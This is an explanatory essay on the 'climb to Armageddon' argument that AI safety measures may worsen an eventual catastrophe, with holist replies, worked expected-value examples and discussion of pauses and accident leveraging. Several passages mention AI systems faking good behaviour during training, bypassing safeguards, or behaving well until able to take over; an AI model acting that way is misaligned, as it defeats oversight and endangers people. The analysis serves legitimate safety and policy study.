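# The holism reply to the "climb to Armageddon" argument against AI safety measures

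## The argument: a climber who is certain to fall

AI safety is research and policy aimed at keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of its urgency comes from the worry that an AI system with superhuman abilities could destroy humanity, whether by accident, through misuse, or because its goals conflict with ours. People who share this worry usually conclude that more safety work is better. In "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?", Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) start from the same worry and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their anti-safety argument is that if AI is bound to fail at some point, measures that postpone the failure give AI time to grow more powerful, which makes the failure worse. One reply, holism, is that we should judge a safety measure by all its consequences, not just the first disaster.

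The three authors are philosophers. Herman Cappelen is at the University of Hong Kong, Josh Dever is at the University of Texas at Austin, and John Hawthorne is at the Australian Catholic University and the University of Southern California. Their preprint dates from May 2024, and *Philosophical Studies* published the final version, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in July 2025 (volume 182, pages 1933–1950). *AI Survival Stories*, a related 2025 paper by Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne, sorts the ways in which humanity might survive the arrival of very powerful AI.

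Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne offer the argument as a puzzle, in the tradition of "apparently sound reasoning that leads to a highly implausible conclusion". Anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant has to decide which premise to give up. The three philosophers suggest that this is hard, calling the argument remarkably robust and somewhat disturbing.

### The climber and the chalk

Suppose you are watching a rock climber start a climb, and you are certain she will fall before she finishes it. Your credence that she will fall, meaning your degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, is 1. When she is 4 feet off the ground, she asks you for chalk. The chalk is a safety device because it helps her hold on, but it will only let her get higher before she falls. If she falls now she will break a few bones, but a fall from much higher up could kill her. Cappelen and colleagues call this case the Doomed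 Rock Climber, and they think it is indisputable that handing her the chalk would be wrong.

The argument uses expected value, the average of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose we score the harm of a fall from 0 (no injury) to 100 (death), and a fall from 4 feet scores 10 while a fall from 40 feet scores 55. Without the chalk, she is certain to fall from 4 feet, so the expected harm is 10. With the chalk, she has an 80% chance of reaching 40 feet before she falls and a 20% chance of slipping at 4 feet anyway, so the expected harm is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 10 = 46. You should therefore withhold the chalk, even though there is a 20% chance that it would have made no difference.

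In the AI version of the argument, power takes the place of height. An AI system is in operation and is becoming more powerful. We are sure that it will fail, that a failure will be worse the more powerful the system is when it happens, and that a particular safety measure would delay the first failure until the system is more powerful. If we are sure of all three, the measure has lower expected value than doing nothing.

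### Four premises

Three certainties are a lot to ask for, so Cappelen and colleagues do most of their work with a weaker version, which they call the "non-deterministic argument". It has four premises:

1. Certain Failure: we are sure that a safety failure will occur.
2. Getting Worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: AI's expected power at its first failure is higher with the safety measure than without it.
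4. Common Decency: we should not do a thing if we expect the world to go worse with it than without it.

The conclusion follows in two steps. Comparison gives us

E(power at first failure | measure) > E(power at first failure | no measure),

where E stands for the expected value given each choice. Getting Worse then turns a difference in power into a difference in harm. In the careful form that the authors put in a footnote, it is a claim about rankings: if we rank our options by AI's expected power at the first failure, we get the same order as if we rank them by how bad we expect the world to be. So

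E(badness | measure) > E(badness | no measure),

and by Common Decency we should not adopt the measure.

Certain Failure does not appear in either step, but the argument depends on it. It guarantees a first failure whichever option we choose, so there is always a "power at first failure" to average. Without it, the comparison can mislead. With the same invented numbers, suppose the chalk gives the climber a 90% chance of reaching the top unhurt and a 10% chance of falling from 40 feet. If she falls, it is from much higher than 4 feet. But the expected harm is only 0.1 × 55 = 5.5, compared with 10 without the chalk, so we should give it to her.

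The authors support Comparison by arguing that a measure which reduces the number of disasters also lengthens the expected wait until the next one, and that AI keeps growing more powerful during the wait. They openly assume that AI gains power gradually and that its dangers rise along the way. They contrast this with the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, whom they read as expecting human-level AI to emerge suddenly and threaten everyone at once. On a view like that, there are no earlier, less harmful disasters to choose instead, so the argument has little force.

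A moral philosopher might first attack the premise Common Decency, on the grounds that perhaps you should keep a promise even when you expect that to make the world slightly worse. Cappelen and colleagues grant that some philosophers reject the premise in its full generality, but they find it "a bit desperate" to escape the argument that way. They seem right, since hardly anyone works on AI safety to keep a promise regardless of the consequences.

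The argument also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. The authors suggest an event that is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They say that other definitions would work too, but that the choice is "delicate", and their own example shows why. For the climber, they define failure as a fall all the way to the ground that kills her, which excludes the fall from 4 feet that they want her to have. In the AI case, an accident that kills 500 people is not a failure under their definition, so a measure that prevents it has not postponed the first failure. The premises count against such a measure only if it also means that the first event with at least 10,000 deaths will involve a more powerful system.

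### Spikes and pillows

A natural objection is that nobody knows how bad a given failure would be. Cappelen and colleagues picture this as a climb with spikes and pillows scattered on the ground below, so that the damage depends on where the climber lands as well as how far she falls. They also allow for luck unrelated to the landing, such as a terrible fall that inspires the climber's mother to save hundreds of other climbers. In the AI case, a more powerful system might help us build better safety devices, and its failure might then do less damage than a weaker system's.

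None of this blocks the argument, because Getting Worse is a premise about average harm. The harm scores of 10 and 55 can be averages over where the climber lands. Suppose she is equally likely to land on pillows or spikes. If she falls from 4 feet, the harm is 0 on pillows and 20 on spikes. If she falls from 40 feet, it is 10 on pillows and 100 on spikes. Falling 40 feet onto pillows is then better than falling 4 feet onto spikes, but the higher fall is still far worse on average.

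To block the argument, we would need evidence that the pillows are mostly under the high part of the climb. The paper says only that the expected damage from a high fall "may be" greater. This is enough to show that uncertainty alone does not refute the premise, but not that the premise is true of AI. Showing that would require some idea of how our defences will grow alongside the systems they are meant to contain.

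### Which safety measures the argument covers

Cappelen and colleagues do not extend the argument to all safety measures. They do not object to sterilising surgical instruments, working through checklists before a flight, locking the front door, or labelling medicines in a hospital. Sterilising scalpels does not obviously help them become more dangerous over time, and locking a door does not help burglars become more capable. Getting Worse and Comparison fail in these cases, so the conclusion does not follow. Cappelen and colleagues also accept ordinary remedies for known harms. If we know that an AI system will infect someone with a dangerous virus tomorrow, we should develop the antiviral, as long as this does not speed up the development of more powerful AI.

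The aircraft case is less clear than the others. Checklists may well have helped to make larger aeroplanes possible, and larger aeroplanes have worse crashes. The paper replies in a footnote that the benefits of mass air travel considerably outweigh the harm of the occasional crash, and that its argument would be stronger if we were moving towards vehicles that carry millions of people. That reply is sensible, but it rests on a judgement about all the consequences of checklists taken together, not about how bad the crash is. A holist would say much the same about AI. The paper leaves the case of nuclear safety open, because one nuclear accident might set off others.

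They also concede that climbing with handles "could be a great idea". Suppose that, instead of giving the climber chalk, you fix easy-to-grip handles to the rock. The handles make a fall less likely, and she can grab at them to slow herself down if she does fall. She will probably get higher than she would have without them, but her fall may do less damage. A fall from higher up may then no longer do more harm, which puts Getting Worse in doubt. In the invented example, if handles got her to 40 feet as often as the chalk did but cut the harm of a fall from there from 55 to 5, the expected harm would be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6, which is lower than if you left her alone.

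This concession is important, although it comes at the end of a section on mitigation. Cappelen and colleagues admit that it is often unclear how existing safety work maps onto their categories, so a real measure may be hard to classify as chalk or a handle. They mention adversarial training, which means training a system on attacks so that it learns to withstand them, as a technique that both limits damage from malicious use and tries to remove weaknesses in advance. Until somebody does the mapping, we can use the argument to test each measure, but not to judge safety work as a whole.

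### A pause does not help AI to climb

Many safety advocates most want AI development to stop, at least for a time. Unlike chalk or handles, a pause does not let AI climb any higher. If a system fails during a pause, it fails at roughly the level of power it had when the pause began.

Two nonprofits have made this demand in some detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that states prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and verify one another's compliance. The agreement centres on limits on the scale of AI training, according to MIRI's announcement. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that the Future of Life Institute collected over 50,000 signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence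 that would last until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely.

The objection that the argument is aimed at the wrong target is only partly right. Cappelen and colleagues say near the end of their paper that, if their reasoning holds, the consequences for regulation could include a ban on certain kinds of AI research or restrictions on hardware, so their argument might support a pause. The objection does count against their wording, because they write that the premises imply we should not provide "AI safety", without qualification. Their premises support a narrower conclusion, that we should not adopt measures that let development continue to a more dangerous first failure.

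How much this narrowing helps depends on whether a pause is available. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. *AI Survival Stories* counts a ban on research as one of four routes to survival, but stresses that developers are in a race that none of them can stop alone. If no pause is coming, the practical choice is between development with safety measures and development without them, and the argument applies in full to that choice.

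Slowing down is a different proposal from stopping, and the industry has begun to support it. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported in September that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace. The Comparison premise concerns how powerful AI is at the first failure, whatever the date, and slower development does not necessarily reduce that power. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want to use the extra time for security measures and stronger oversight. If those measures delay failure without preventing it, they are like the climber's chalk, which postpones the fall until the climber is higher.

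### Three replies

Cappelen and colleagues sort the replies to their argument into Optimism, Mitigation and Holism, and allow that a critic may combine them.

Optimists reject Certain Failure because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Showing that disasters will become rarer isn't enough, since a longer wait makes the eventual disaster worse. The paper gives three reasons to doubt that safety can stay ahead of danger. Bottlenecking is the problem that safety depends on fallible people, rules and devices. The Perfection Barrier is that safety gets steeply harder to improve as it nears perfection, while causing damage needs no precision. Equilibrium Fluctuation is that danger will sometimes exceed safety even if the two are equal on average.

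Mitigators accept that the climber will fall but reject Getting Worse, because they think we can put a net under her. The paper replies that the same three obstacles limit the net, and that undoing damage is harder than preventing it, since nobody can bring back the dead. It adds that mitigation may also delay some failures until AI is more powerful.

Holists can accept nearly all of the argument so far, including that safety measures will make the first failure worse. But they deny that this settles what we should do. They may argue that a serious failure teaches us something, that AI does enough good before it fails, or that smaller disasters are worth preventing even if we cannot avoid a larger one later.

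## Counting every disaster: the village, the town and the city

In their preprint, Cappelen and colleagues define holists as critics who accept that a safety measure will make the first failure worse, but judge the measure by its overall consequences. They discuss three forms of holism, which a critic may combine. Learning-from-failure holism is the view that a more serious first failure teaches lessons that prevent or soften later ones. Net-positive-impact holism is the view that the good AI does before it fails can outweigh the eventual catastrophe. Point-of-no-return holism is the view that if the final catastrophe will happen anyway, we should still prevent the smaller disasters before it. According to the abstract of the journal version, Cappelen and colleagues think that Bottlenecking, the Perfection Barrier and Equilibrium Fluctuation pose problems for all the replies they consider.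 But of the three forms of holism, they use these obstacles only against learning-from-failure holism in the preprint. Their answers to the other two are about uncertainty and timing.

Few people have replied to the paper, and the replies barely discuss holism. A LessWrong thread, *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, drew a few short comments. One commenter accepted that their own proposed alignment methods were vulnerable to the argument, and another objected that the paper overlooks pausing. Two longer commentaries, *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) and *Defending Alignment* (Svarc, 2025), respond to *AI Survival Stories* instead. Svarc argues that *AI Survival Stories* fails to show that extremely powerful AI systems would come into destructive conflict with humanity, which bears on how sure of doom we should be.

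### Bundles of safety measures

"Holism" could also suggest a different reply, that we should judge safety measures together because they protect us in combination. Engineers call this defence in depth. This is a reason to think failure is less likely, so it counts against Certain Failure. Holists in the paper's sense, however, can grant that a failure will happen and ask what else will happen.

Suppose four safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and harm occurs only if all four fail. If the failures are independent, the joint failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. If they are fully correlated, it is 10%, and three of the four safeguards add nothing. Partial correlation can be almost as bad. If a single flaw defeats all four safeguards 5% of the time, the joint failure rate is at least 5%, however many safeguards with the same flaw we add.

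Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as we intend, to see how far they share weaknesses. They checked each technique against seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. Three techniques that are easy to add to current training shared almost all their failure modes: training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI system, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system. All three might fail, for example, if a system learned early on to fake good behaviour during training.

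Dung and Mai found that a better combination is debate, where two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, where researchers identify and alter a system's internal representations. Each covers most of the other's weaknesses, although both could fail if a system generalises from its training in a dangerous way. Their theoretical analysis, which they call exploratory, does not establish how strongly failures are correlated in practice. They also cite Bottlenecking as a reason to have several layers of protection.

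Grossi finds a similar dependence in *AI Survival Stories*, where humanity survives if at least one of four layers holds: a technical barrier to very powerful AI, a ban, alignment or oversight. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing once the previous ones have failed, the chance of doom is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. But oversight may rely on aligned AI. If half of its chance of success comes from methods that do, it has only a 25% chance of working once alignment has failed. The chance of doom is then 0.5³ × 0.75, or about 9.4%. If some methods of oversight also depend on a ban, the chance of doom rises to about 10.4%.

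Even a bundle with independent layers does not answer the anti-safety argument if some failure is still certain. It only delays the failure, and Cappelen and colleagues think delay makes the failure worse. To answer them without denying Certain Failure, we have to look at what happens before and after the first failure.

### The terrorist's three targets

Cappelen and colleagues illustrate point-of-no-return holism with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save the village but not the town or the city.

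| | Save the village | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the first attack | 30,000 | 2,000 |
| Deaths in all attacks | 430,000 | 432,000 |

Letting the village burn would keep the first attack as small as possible, but it is clearly wrong, as Cappelen and colleagues agree. Saving the village makes the first attack bigger only because the small attack no longer comes before the one on the town. Nobody in the town dies who would otherwise have lived. So ranking your options by the size of the first disaster can give the opposite order from ranking them by total harm.

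It is right to withhold the chalk from the climber because she falls only once. If she does not fall from 4 feet, she falls from higher up, so the chalk replaces a small harm with a large one. The terrorist will attack the town whether or not he attacks the village, so saving the village does not cause the larger harm. For AI, the question is whether preventing a small disaster causes a larger one or whether the larger one was coming anyway. We cannot answer this just by knowing that the next disaster will be larger.

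### Which premise the case refutes

Cappelen and colleagues classify holism as an attack on Comparison, the premise that the safety measure raises AI's expected power at its first failure. The terrorist case does not fit this classification. If the size of an attack stands for power, Comparison is true, because saving the village raises the size of the first attack from 2,000 to 30,000.

The false premise is Getting Worse, which requires that our options rank the same by power at the first failure as they do by expected harm. Cappelen and colleagues themselves say that the mistake in the terrorist case is to think that two such rankings match. Their definition also supports rejecting Getting Worse, since holists who accept that safety makes the first failure worse have little reason to reject Comparison.

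You can defend Comparison by showing that safety measures postpone failure while AI grows more powerful. To defend Getting Worse, you need a claim about everything that follows from each option, including later disasters, and not just evidence that a more powerful system would have a worse accident.

The attack on the village causes fewer than the 10,000 deaths that make an event a failure. The first failure is therefore the attack on the town whether or not you save the village, so Comparison is false and the anti-safety argument does not imply that you should let the village burn. But if we multiply all the figures by ten, the village has 20,000 people, its destruction counts as a failure, and the two rankings conflict again.

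### Whether losing the village could save the town

In the terrorist case, we are certain that the later attacks will happen and that saving the village will not affect them. Cappelen and colleagues reply that our situation with AI is different. They think we cannot be completely sure of an AI Armageddon, since a superintelligent system might ignore us, as we ignore ants, or turn its attention to other parts of the universe. And if the attack on the town is not certain, the destruction of the village might make it less likely by prompting the town to improve its security.

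Uncertainty about the attack on the town does not by itself change the answer. If the town has a 60% chance of being attacked whatever happens to the village, saving the village still saves 2,000 lives. Letting the village burn can be better only if losing it makes the attack on the town less likely. If losing it lowers that chance by d, 2,000 people die in the village and 30,000 × d lives are saved in the town on average, so letting the village burn is better only if d is more than 2,000/30,000, or about 6.7 percentage points.

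That is a demanding condition, but it gets easier to meet as the later disaster gets larger. Losing the village would only have to make the attack on the city half a percentage point less likely. If the later disaster would kill all 8 billion people on Earth, a reduction of 1 in 4 million would be enough. This helps Cappelen and colleagues, because a tiny effect on the chance of extinction could outweigh a large accident. But it helps their opponents just as much, because preventing the accident would be twice as valuable if it also lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 4 million. So it matters a great deal whether an accident raises or lowers the chance of extinction, and we may have no way of measuring an effect that small.

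A smaller disaster may not protect us. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence and concludes that a limited disaster would not by itself change the race. In the model, a catastrophe harms a developer equally whether it leads or follows, so developers have no new reason to hold back when they learn that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought. The exception is a disaster severe enough to make governments impose liability or similar rules.

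Grossi describes how even a strong public reaction to a disaster could backfire. In this scenario, humanity tries to ban powerful AI, and research loses its funding. Powerful AI arrives anyway, more slowly and mostly by improving itself, and our methods for controlling it are out of date by then. Grossi suggests that something similar may have happened with nuclear power, where accidents halted research that could have produced safer reactors.

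Preventing early harm might also make later harm less likely. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger from every later model. The paper adds up the danger over the whole course of development, as a holist would want. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, is 75%. If a lab first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the same development path, the chance falls to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

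These figures are estimates that Gan bases on forecasters' judgements and an assumed minimum for how productive safety research is. They illustrate how safety work can reduce total risk even if AI ends up just as powerful. They also depend on rejecting Certain Failure. If the catastrophe were certain on both paths, safety research could at most change when it happened or how bad it was.

Cappelen and colleagues end this part of their reply by agreeing that the net effect of safety measures in such a scenario requires "careful holistic consideration". This is a significant concession, because it means we have to do the calculation that holists asked for and can't judge safety measures only by the AI's power at the first failure. The calculation may still not favor safety measures.

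### Whether safety could bring the end forward

In their other reply, they grant that Armageddon is certain but argue that safety measures might still affect when it happens. If AI seems safe, it may attract more funding, which speeds up progress towards dangerous AI and brings Armageddon forward. Safety measures would then save people from earlier disasters but leave everyone with less time.

If Armageddon kills everyone and the world's population stays at 8 billion until then, bringing it forward by one day takes away 8 billion days of life, or about 22 million life-years. A measure that saves a million people ten years before Armageddon gains at most 10 million life-years, because nobody outlives Armageddon. If the measure also brings Armageddon forward by 11 hours, that cancels the whole gain.

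But a measure that delays Armageddon by a day gains 22 million life-years, so the value of a safety measure depends on whether it delays Armageddon or hastens it. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, gives a related reason to think that some safety work hastens it. Company leaders and governments are unlikely to deploy an AI system while it has safety problems that they can easily understand. If researchers solve those problems, deployment comes sooner, which leaves less time to solve the problems that leaders don't notice or understand. Dai concludes that work on the easily understood problems may have low or even negative expected value.

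Several commenters on the post doubted that leaders wait for safety at all. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving Grok, the company's chatbot. If companies get funded regardless of how safe their AI seems, making it seem safer will not bring in much more money. Dai also mentions a counterargument from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that we may need to work on today's obvious problems to learn how to solve the harder ones.

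The claim that safety hastens Armageddon is consistent with the claim that it postpones failure, which Cappelen and colleagues use to support Comparison. Suppose that without a safety measure there would be a smaller disaster in 2035 and Armageddon in 2060. With the measure, the smaller disaster doesn't happen, funding increases, and Armageddon comes in 2055. The measure then delays the first failure by 20 years and brings Armageddon forward by five.

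However, this combination needs more support than either claim does alone. A measure that makes AI systems less likely to fail should normally delay the last failure as well as the first. For Armageddon to come sooner, the extra funding would have to bring it forward by more than the measure delays it. Cappelen and colleagues call this "one possibility", and conclude only that it is unclear whether saving people along the way reduces the overall harm. That is a fair reply to someone who is sure that it does, but it is not a reason to expect safety measures to make things worse. And if timing matters this much, that favours measures that slow development down, such as a pause.

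### The good that AI does before it fails

Net-positive-impact holists think AI may do enough good to make up for the catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues compare them to a climber who knows she may well die but thinks the climb is worth it for the mountaineering knowledge, her own achievement and the people she will inspire. Before Armageddon, AI might save us from horrific illnesses and nuclear disasters, and help us fight off an alien invasion.

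This counts in favour of a safety measure only if the measure adds to the good, which it might do by keeping AI running for longer before it fails. Suppose AI saves a million lives a year, and a measure postpones its first failure by three years but makes that failure deadlier. The measure saves 3 million lives in the extra years. If it raises the death toll of the failure from 2 million to 4 million, it is worth having, because the lives saved outnumber the 2 million extra deaths. If it raises the toll to 6 million, it is not, because there are 4 million extra deaths.

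The size of the failure also matters a great deal. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. If AI prevented just 1% of those deaths, it would save 10,000 people, the minimum death toll for a failure, in about six days. So if we are certain only of a failure on that scale, the benefits could easily outweigh it.

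The death of everyone is much harder to outweigh. Bostrom estimates the trade-off for people alive today, assuming that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with the medicine it could provide. Launching superintelligence immediately then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400). But Bostrom treats the catastrophe as a risk. If it were certain to happen after 20 years, nobody would get the 1,400 years, and those 20 years would have to be more than twice as good as ordinary ones to make up for the 40 they would otherwise expect. Net-positive-impact holism is therefore much more plausible if the inevitable failure leaves most people alive.

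Cappelen and colleagues reply that such sums are highly speculative. AI could cure cancer, but it could also create a horrific virus, and it might give us longer lives that are not worth living. They have no strong views about the balance, but gambling on overall goodness seems dangerous to them.

But their own argument also depends on this sum. Getting Worse is about how bad we expect the world to be, and the world includes the good that AI does. To accept the premise, we have to think that the extra harm from a more powerful system's failure is greater than the extra good from having that system. If nobody can weigh these things, nobody is in a position to accept Getting Worse either.

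Cappelen and colleagues could say that the benefits of powerful AI systems are less certain than the harms, because the systems can do damage without any precision, while benefits require things to go right. That is a reason to expect the harms to be larger. But it is a judgement about the overall balance, the kind they criticise holists for making, and holists can dispute it with evidence about what AI is doing.

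A more radical response is that we cannot assign meaningful probabilities here. Grossi distinguishes risk, where we know the odds, from uncertainty, where we do not, and shows how unstable estimates of doom can be. Suppose we add a layer for "other ways to survive" to the four in *AI Survival Stories* and give it a 50% chance of failing. The chance of doom halves from 6.25% to about 3.1%. If that layer turns out to contain four separate ways to survive, each with a 50% chance of failing, the chance of doom drops to 0.39%.

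Cappelen and colleagues list this kind of scepticism among the replies that still need exploring. It would not help net-positive-impact holism, which depends on being able to compare benefits with harms. But it would weaken the anti-safety argument more, because that argument is supposed to justify letting a preventable disaster happen.

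## Learning from a first failure: repeated climbs and a city saved in 2030

Learning-from-failure holists think a serious first AI failure changes the ones that follow, whereas the terrorist will attack the town whatever happens to the village. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this view with a climber who goes on climbing after she falls. Without chalk, she has a minor fall and learns little about the risks she is taking. With chalk, she has a worse fall and breaks her ankle, which forces her to face those risks and change how she climbs. Similarly, a more severe first AI failure might show researchers where a system is vulnerable and which safety measures don't work.

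The injuries in this story are milder than those of the Doomed Rock Climber. A low fall should already hurt her enough to teach her something, and she couldn't learn from a fatal one. So learning-from-failure holism can only help if we survive the more serious failure. Nobody would be left to apply the lesson if a safety measure turned a first failure that kills 10,000 people into one that kills everyone.

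### From each climb to all of them

Cappelen and colleagues' main answer is that "if we're right about a climb, then we're right about each climb". If chalk makes one climb worse, it makes the next one worse for the same reason, so counting more climbs only strengthens the case against chalk. They add that the burden of proof is on learning holists, who agree with them about a single climb.

Suppose the climber will fall three times, and each fall does 10 points of harm without chalk and 20 with it. If the falls don't affect one another, the total harm is 30 without chalk and 60 with it, so the argument is right that the climber is better off without chalk.

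Now suppose a 10-point fall teaches her nothing, but a 20-point fall makes her so careful that her later falls do only a fifth of the damage. Chalk still doubles the harm of any given fall.

| | First fall | Second fall | Third fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never give chalk | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Always give chalk | 20 | 4 | 4 | 28 |
| Give chalk on the first climb only | 20 | 2 | 2 | 24 |

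On every climb, whatever has happened before, the climber would have a milder fall without chalk. But she is better off if you always give her chalk than if you never do, because the chalk on the first climb changes how she climbs afterwards. You can infer what is best over all the climbs from what is best on each one only if one failure does not affect the next, and learning holists think it does.

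The example gives only limited support to safety measures, though. Always giving chalk is only slightly better than never giving it, and it is best to stop once she has learned from the serious fall. If that fall only halved the damage of later ones, always giving chalk would bring the total to 40, and giving it on the first climb alone would do no better than never giving it, at 30. Cappelen and colleagues also argue that Bottlenecking, the Perfection Barrier and Equilibrium Fluctuation limit how much we can learn, which would make large improvements like the one in the table less likely.

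In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues consider a more extreme view, on which the first failure with safety measures ends all climbing forever, while the first failure without them is too mild to end it. The climber in their example would give up after one 20-point fall instead of going on to have three 10-point falls. They call this view "somewhat naive" but admit that they have no "knock down argument" against it. This matters because someone who holds the view can accept that failure is certain and that safety measures make the first failure worse, and still favor safety measures.

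### How much more a worse failure teaches

Learning can also favour the anti-safety side. Suppose the climber learns as much from a 10-point fall as from a 20-point fall. If you never give her chalk, she learns the same lesson from an earlier, milder fall, and the total harm is now 10 + 2 + 2 = 14. If you always give her chalk, the total is still 28.

The dispute therefore turns on how lessons grow with the severity of a failure. Let L(s) be the later harm that we avoid because of what we learn from a first failure of severity s. Suppose a safety measure raises the severity of the first failure from a to b and has no other effect on later failures. The measure is better overall only if

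L(b) − L(a) > b − a.

The extra lessons have to prevent more harm than the extra severity causes. If the first failure kills 10,000 people without the measure and 40,000 with it, the lessons from the deadlier failure have to save over 30,000 more lives than the lessons from the smaller one.

This seems unlikely for technical lessons. If a flaw lets an AI system get past its safeguards, engineers can often learn as much about the flaw from an attempt that hurts nobody as from one that kills thousands. Political lessons may depend more on the death toll, since governments can ignore a small accident more easily than a large one. They may even do nothing unless the damage passes some threshold. A safety measure that pushed the first failure just over this threshold could then save lives in the long run, but one that pushed it well beyond the threshold would cause more deaths without teaching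 much more. Cappelen and colleagues give no evidence about which of these patterns to expect from AI.

We may also learn without suffering a failure. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) suggest in *Automation and its Discontents* that preventing minor accidents teaches us how to prevent catastrophic ones. If they are right, we can learn from safety measures that succeed, and defenders of those measures don't have to hope for a more serious failure.

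### The Crucial Scenario

*AI Survival Stories* describes a case in which a safety measure prevents people from learning. Cappelen and colleagues call it the Crucial Scenario. In 2030, a very powerful AI system can destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes to halt AI development. AI labs then build a more powerful system that can bypass the 2030 technology. They release it in 2040, and it destroys humanity.

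This looks like the climber and the chalk, since the safety technology replaces a smaller failure with a much larger one. But saving the city is harmful only if its destruction would have led people to stop building more powerful systems. If development had continued anyway, the city would have been destroyed in 2030 and everyone else killed in 2040.

So the anti-safety side also relies on learning from failure. A low fall ends the doomed climber's climb, but an AI failure does not end AI development unless somebody decides to end it. This is awkward for Cappelen and Hawthorne, who worked on both papers, because a footnote in the earlier one calls it naive to think that a severe first failure would end all climbing, while the Crucial Scenario depends on a city's destruction having much the same effect. *AI Survival Stories* claims only that accidents may raise the chance of a ban, but learning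 holists can likewise make the weaker claim that a severe first failure makes the climbing more likely to stop.

Even a modest effect on the chance of a ban could outweigh the loss of a city. Suppose the city has 100,000 inhabitants, destroying it would make a lasting ban 5 percentage points more likely, and the ban would lower the chance of extinction by 20 percentage points. Destroying the city then lowers the chance of extinction by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, or one percentage point, which saves 80 million lives on average if the world has 8 billion people. But as with the village, an equal effect in the other direction would cancel this out, for example if losing the city set off a military AI race.

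Cappelen and colleagues accept that the downside of preventing an accident in this way is hard to estimate. They also say their scenario does not imply that we should let any given accident happen, because preventing it may barely change the chance of a ban and avoids the direct harm.

When a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a city, the result is a near-accident, and Cappelen and colleagues themselves suggest that near-accidents may be enough to bring about a ban. The scenario stipulates that nobody reacts to this one, but if people used it to campaign for a ban, they might save both the city and humanity.

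### Accident leveraging

Such a campaign would be accident leveraging, which means using an AI accident or near-accident to win a ban on developing more dangerous systems. Cappelen and colleagues contrast it with accident prevention, the aim of much current safety research. They suggest that people who take leveraging seriously may prefer laws that make AI companies pay for the damage they cause over laws that require a licence before release. They also recommend holding the whole industry responsible, not just a few bad actors.

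*AI Survival Stories* describes three features that make an accident more likely to produce a ban. The first is size, although larger accidents are less likely to happen, and the largest might leave too few survivors to ban anything. The second is that an AI system clearly caused the accident, since people will be tempted to blame human error. The third is that developers could not easily have avoided the accident by tweaking the system. Such an accident might also help governments coordinate, for example by making it obvious which capability to ban.

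Cappelen and colleagues' historical examples are the Hindenburg disaster, which they say ended the development of airships; the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima; and the Covid pandemic, which led to calls for a global agreement on preventing pandemics. The claim about the Hindenburg is too strong, since the US Navy flew airships until the early 1960s, decades after the 1937 crash.

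Their claim about nuclear power also needs qualifying. They write that the United States has not built a nuclear plant "from scratch" since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which injured nobody. But after 1979 utilities completed dozens of reactors that were already under construction, and two entirely new reactors began commercial operation at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. Vogtle already had two older reactors, so the claim is defensible only if "from scratch" means on a new site. Three Mile Island was also not the only cause of the decline, because utilities had been cancelling orders before the accident as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected.

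Even with these corrections, the nuclear example suggests that the size of an accident is a poor guide to its political effects. Three Mile Island injured no one, but it made nuclear plants much harder to build. Cappelen and colleagues point out that air pollution kills roughly 7 million people a year and cars kill over a million, but nobody has banned cars, and cars keep getting larger. If an accident can have a large political effect without killing anyone, we may not need to lose a city to get a ban. That weakens both the Crucial Scenario and the holists' claim that we need a more severe first failure.

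Cappelen and colleagues are looking for a ban that would protect humanity for thousands of years, but they also note that none of their examples has held back a technology for nearly that long.

### Objections to leveraging accidents

Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed. They also doubt that the strategy would work. If an AI system kills a few people, those who profit from AI can call it a glitch they can fix, but if a system nearly destroys humanity, it may be too late to regain control.

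Their biggest worry is that there may be no serious warning at all. A dangerous AI system might behave well until it is powerful enough to take over, so there would be no earlier accident to use. This would also undermine learning-from-failure holism, which depends on a first failure that people survive and can learn from.

Sterri and Skjelbred propose using unrest over job losses instead, because widespread unemployment is harder to dismiss as a glitch. In their December 2025 reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that such unrest has usually only delayed automation, as with the Luddites, who failed to keep machines out of the English textile industry. Unrest in one country also does little to change AI policy in another.

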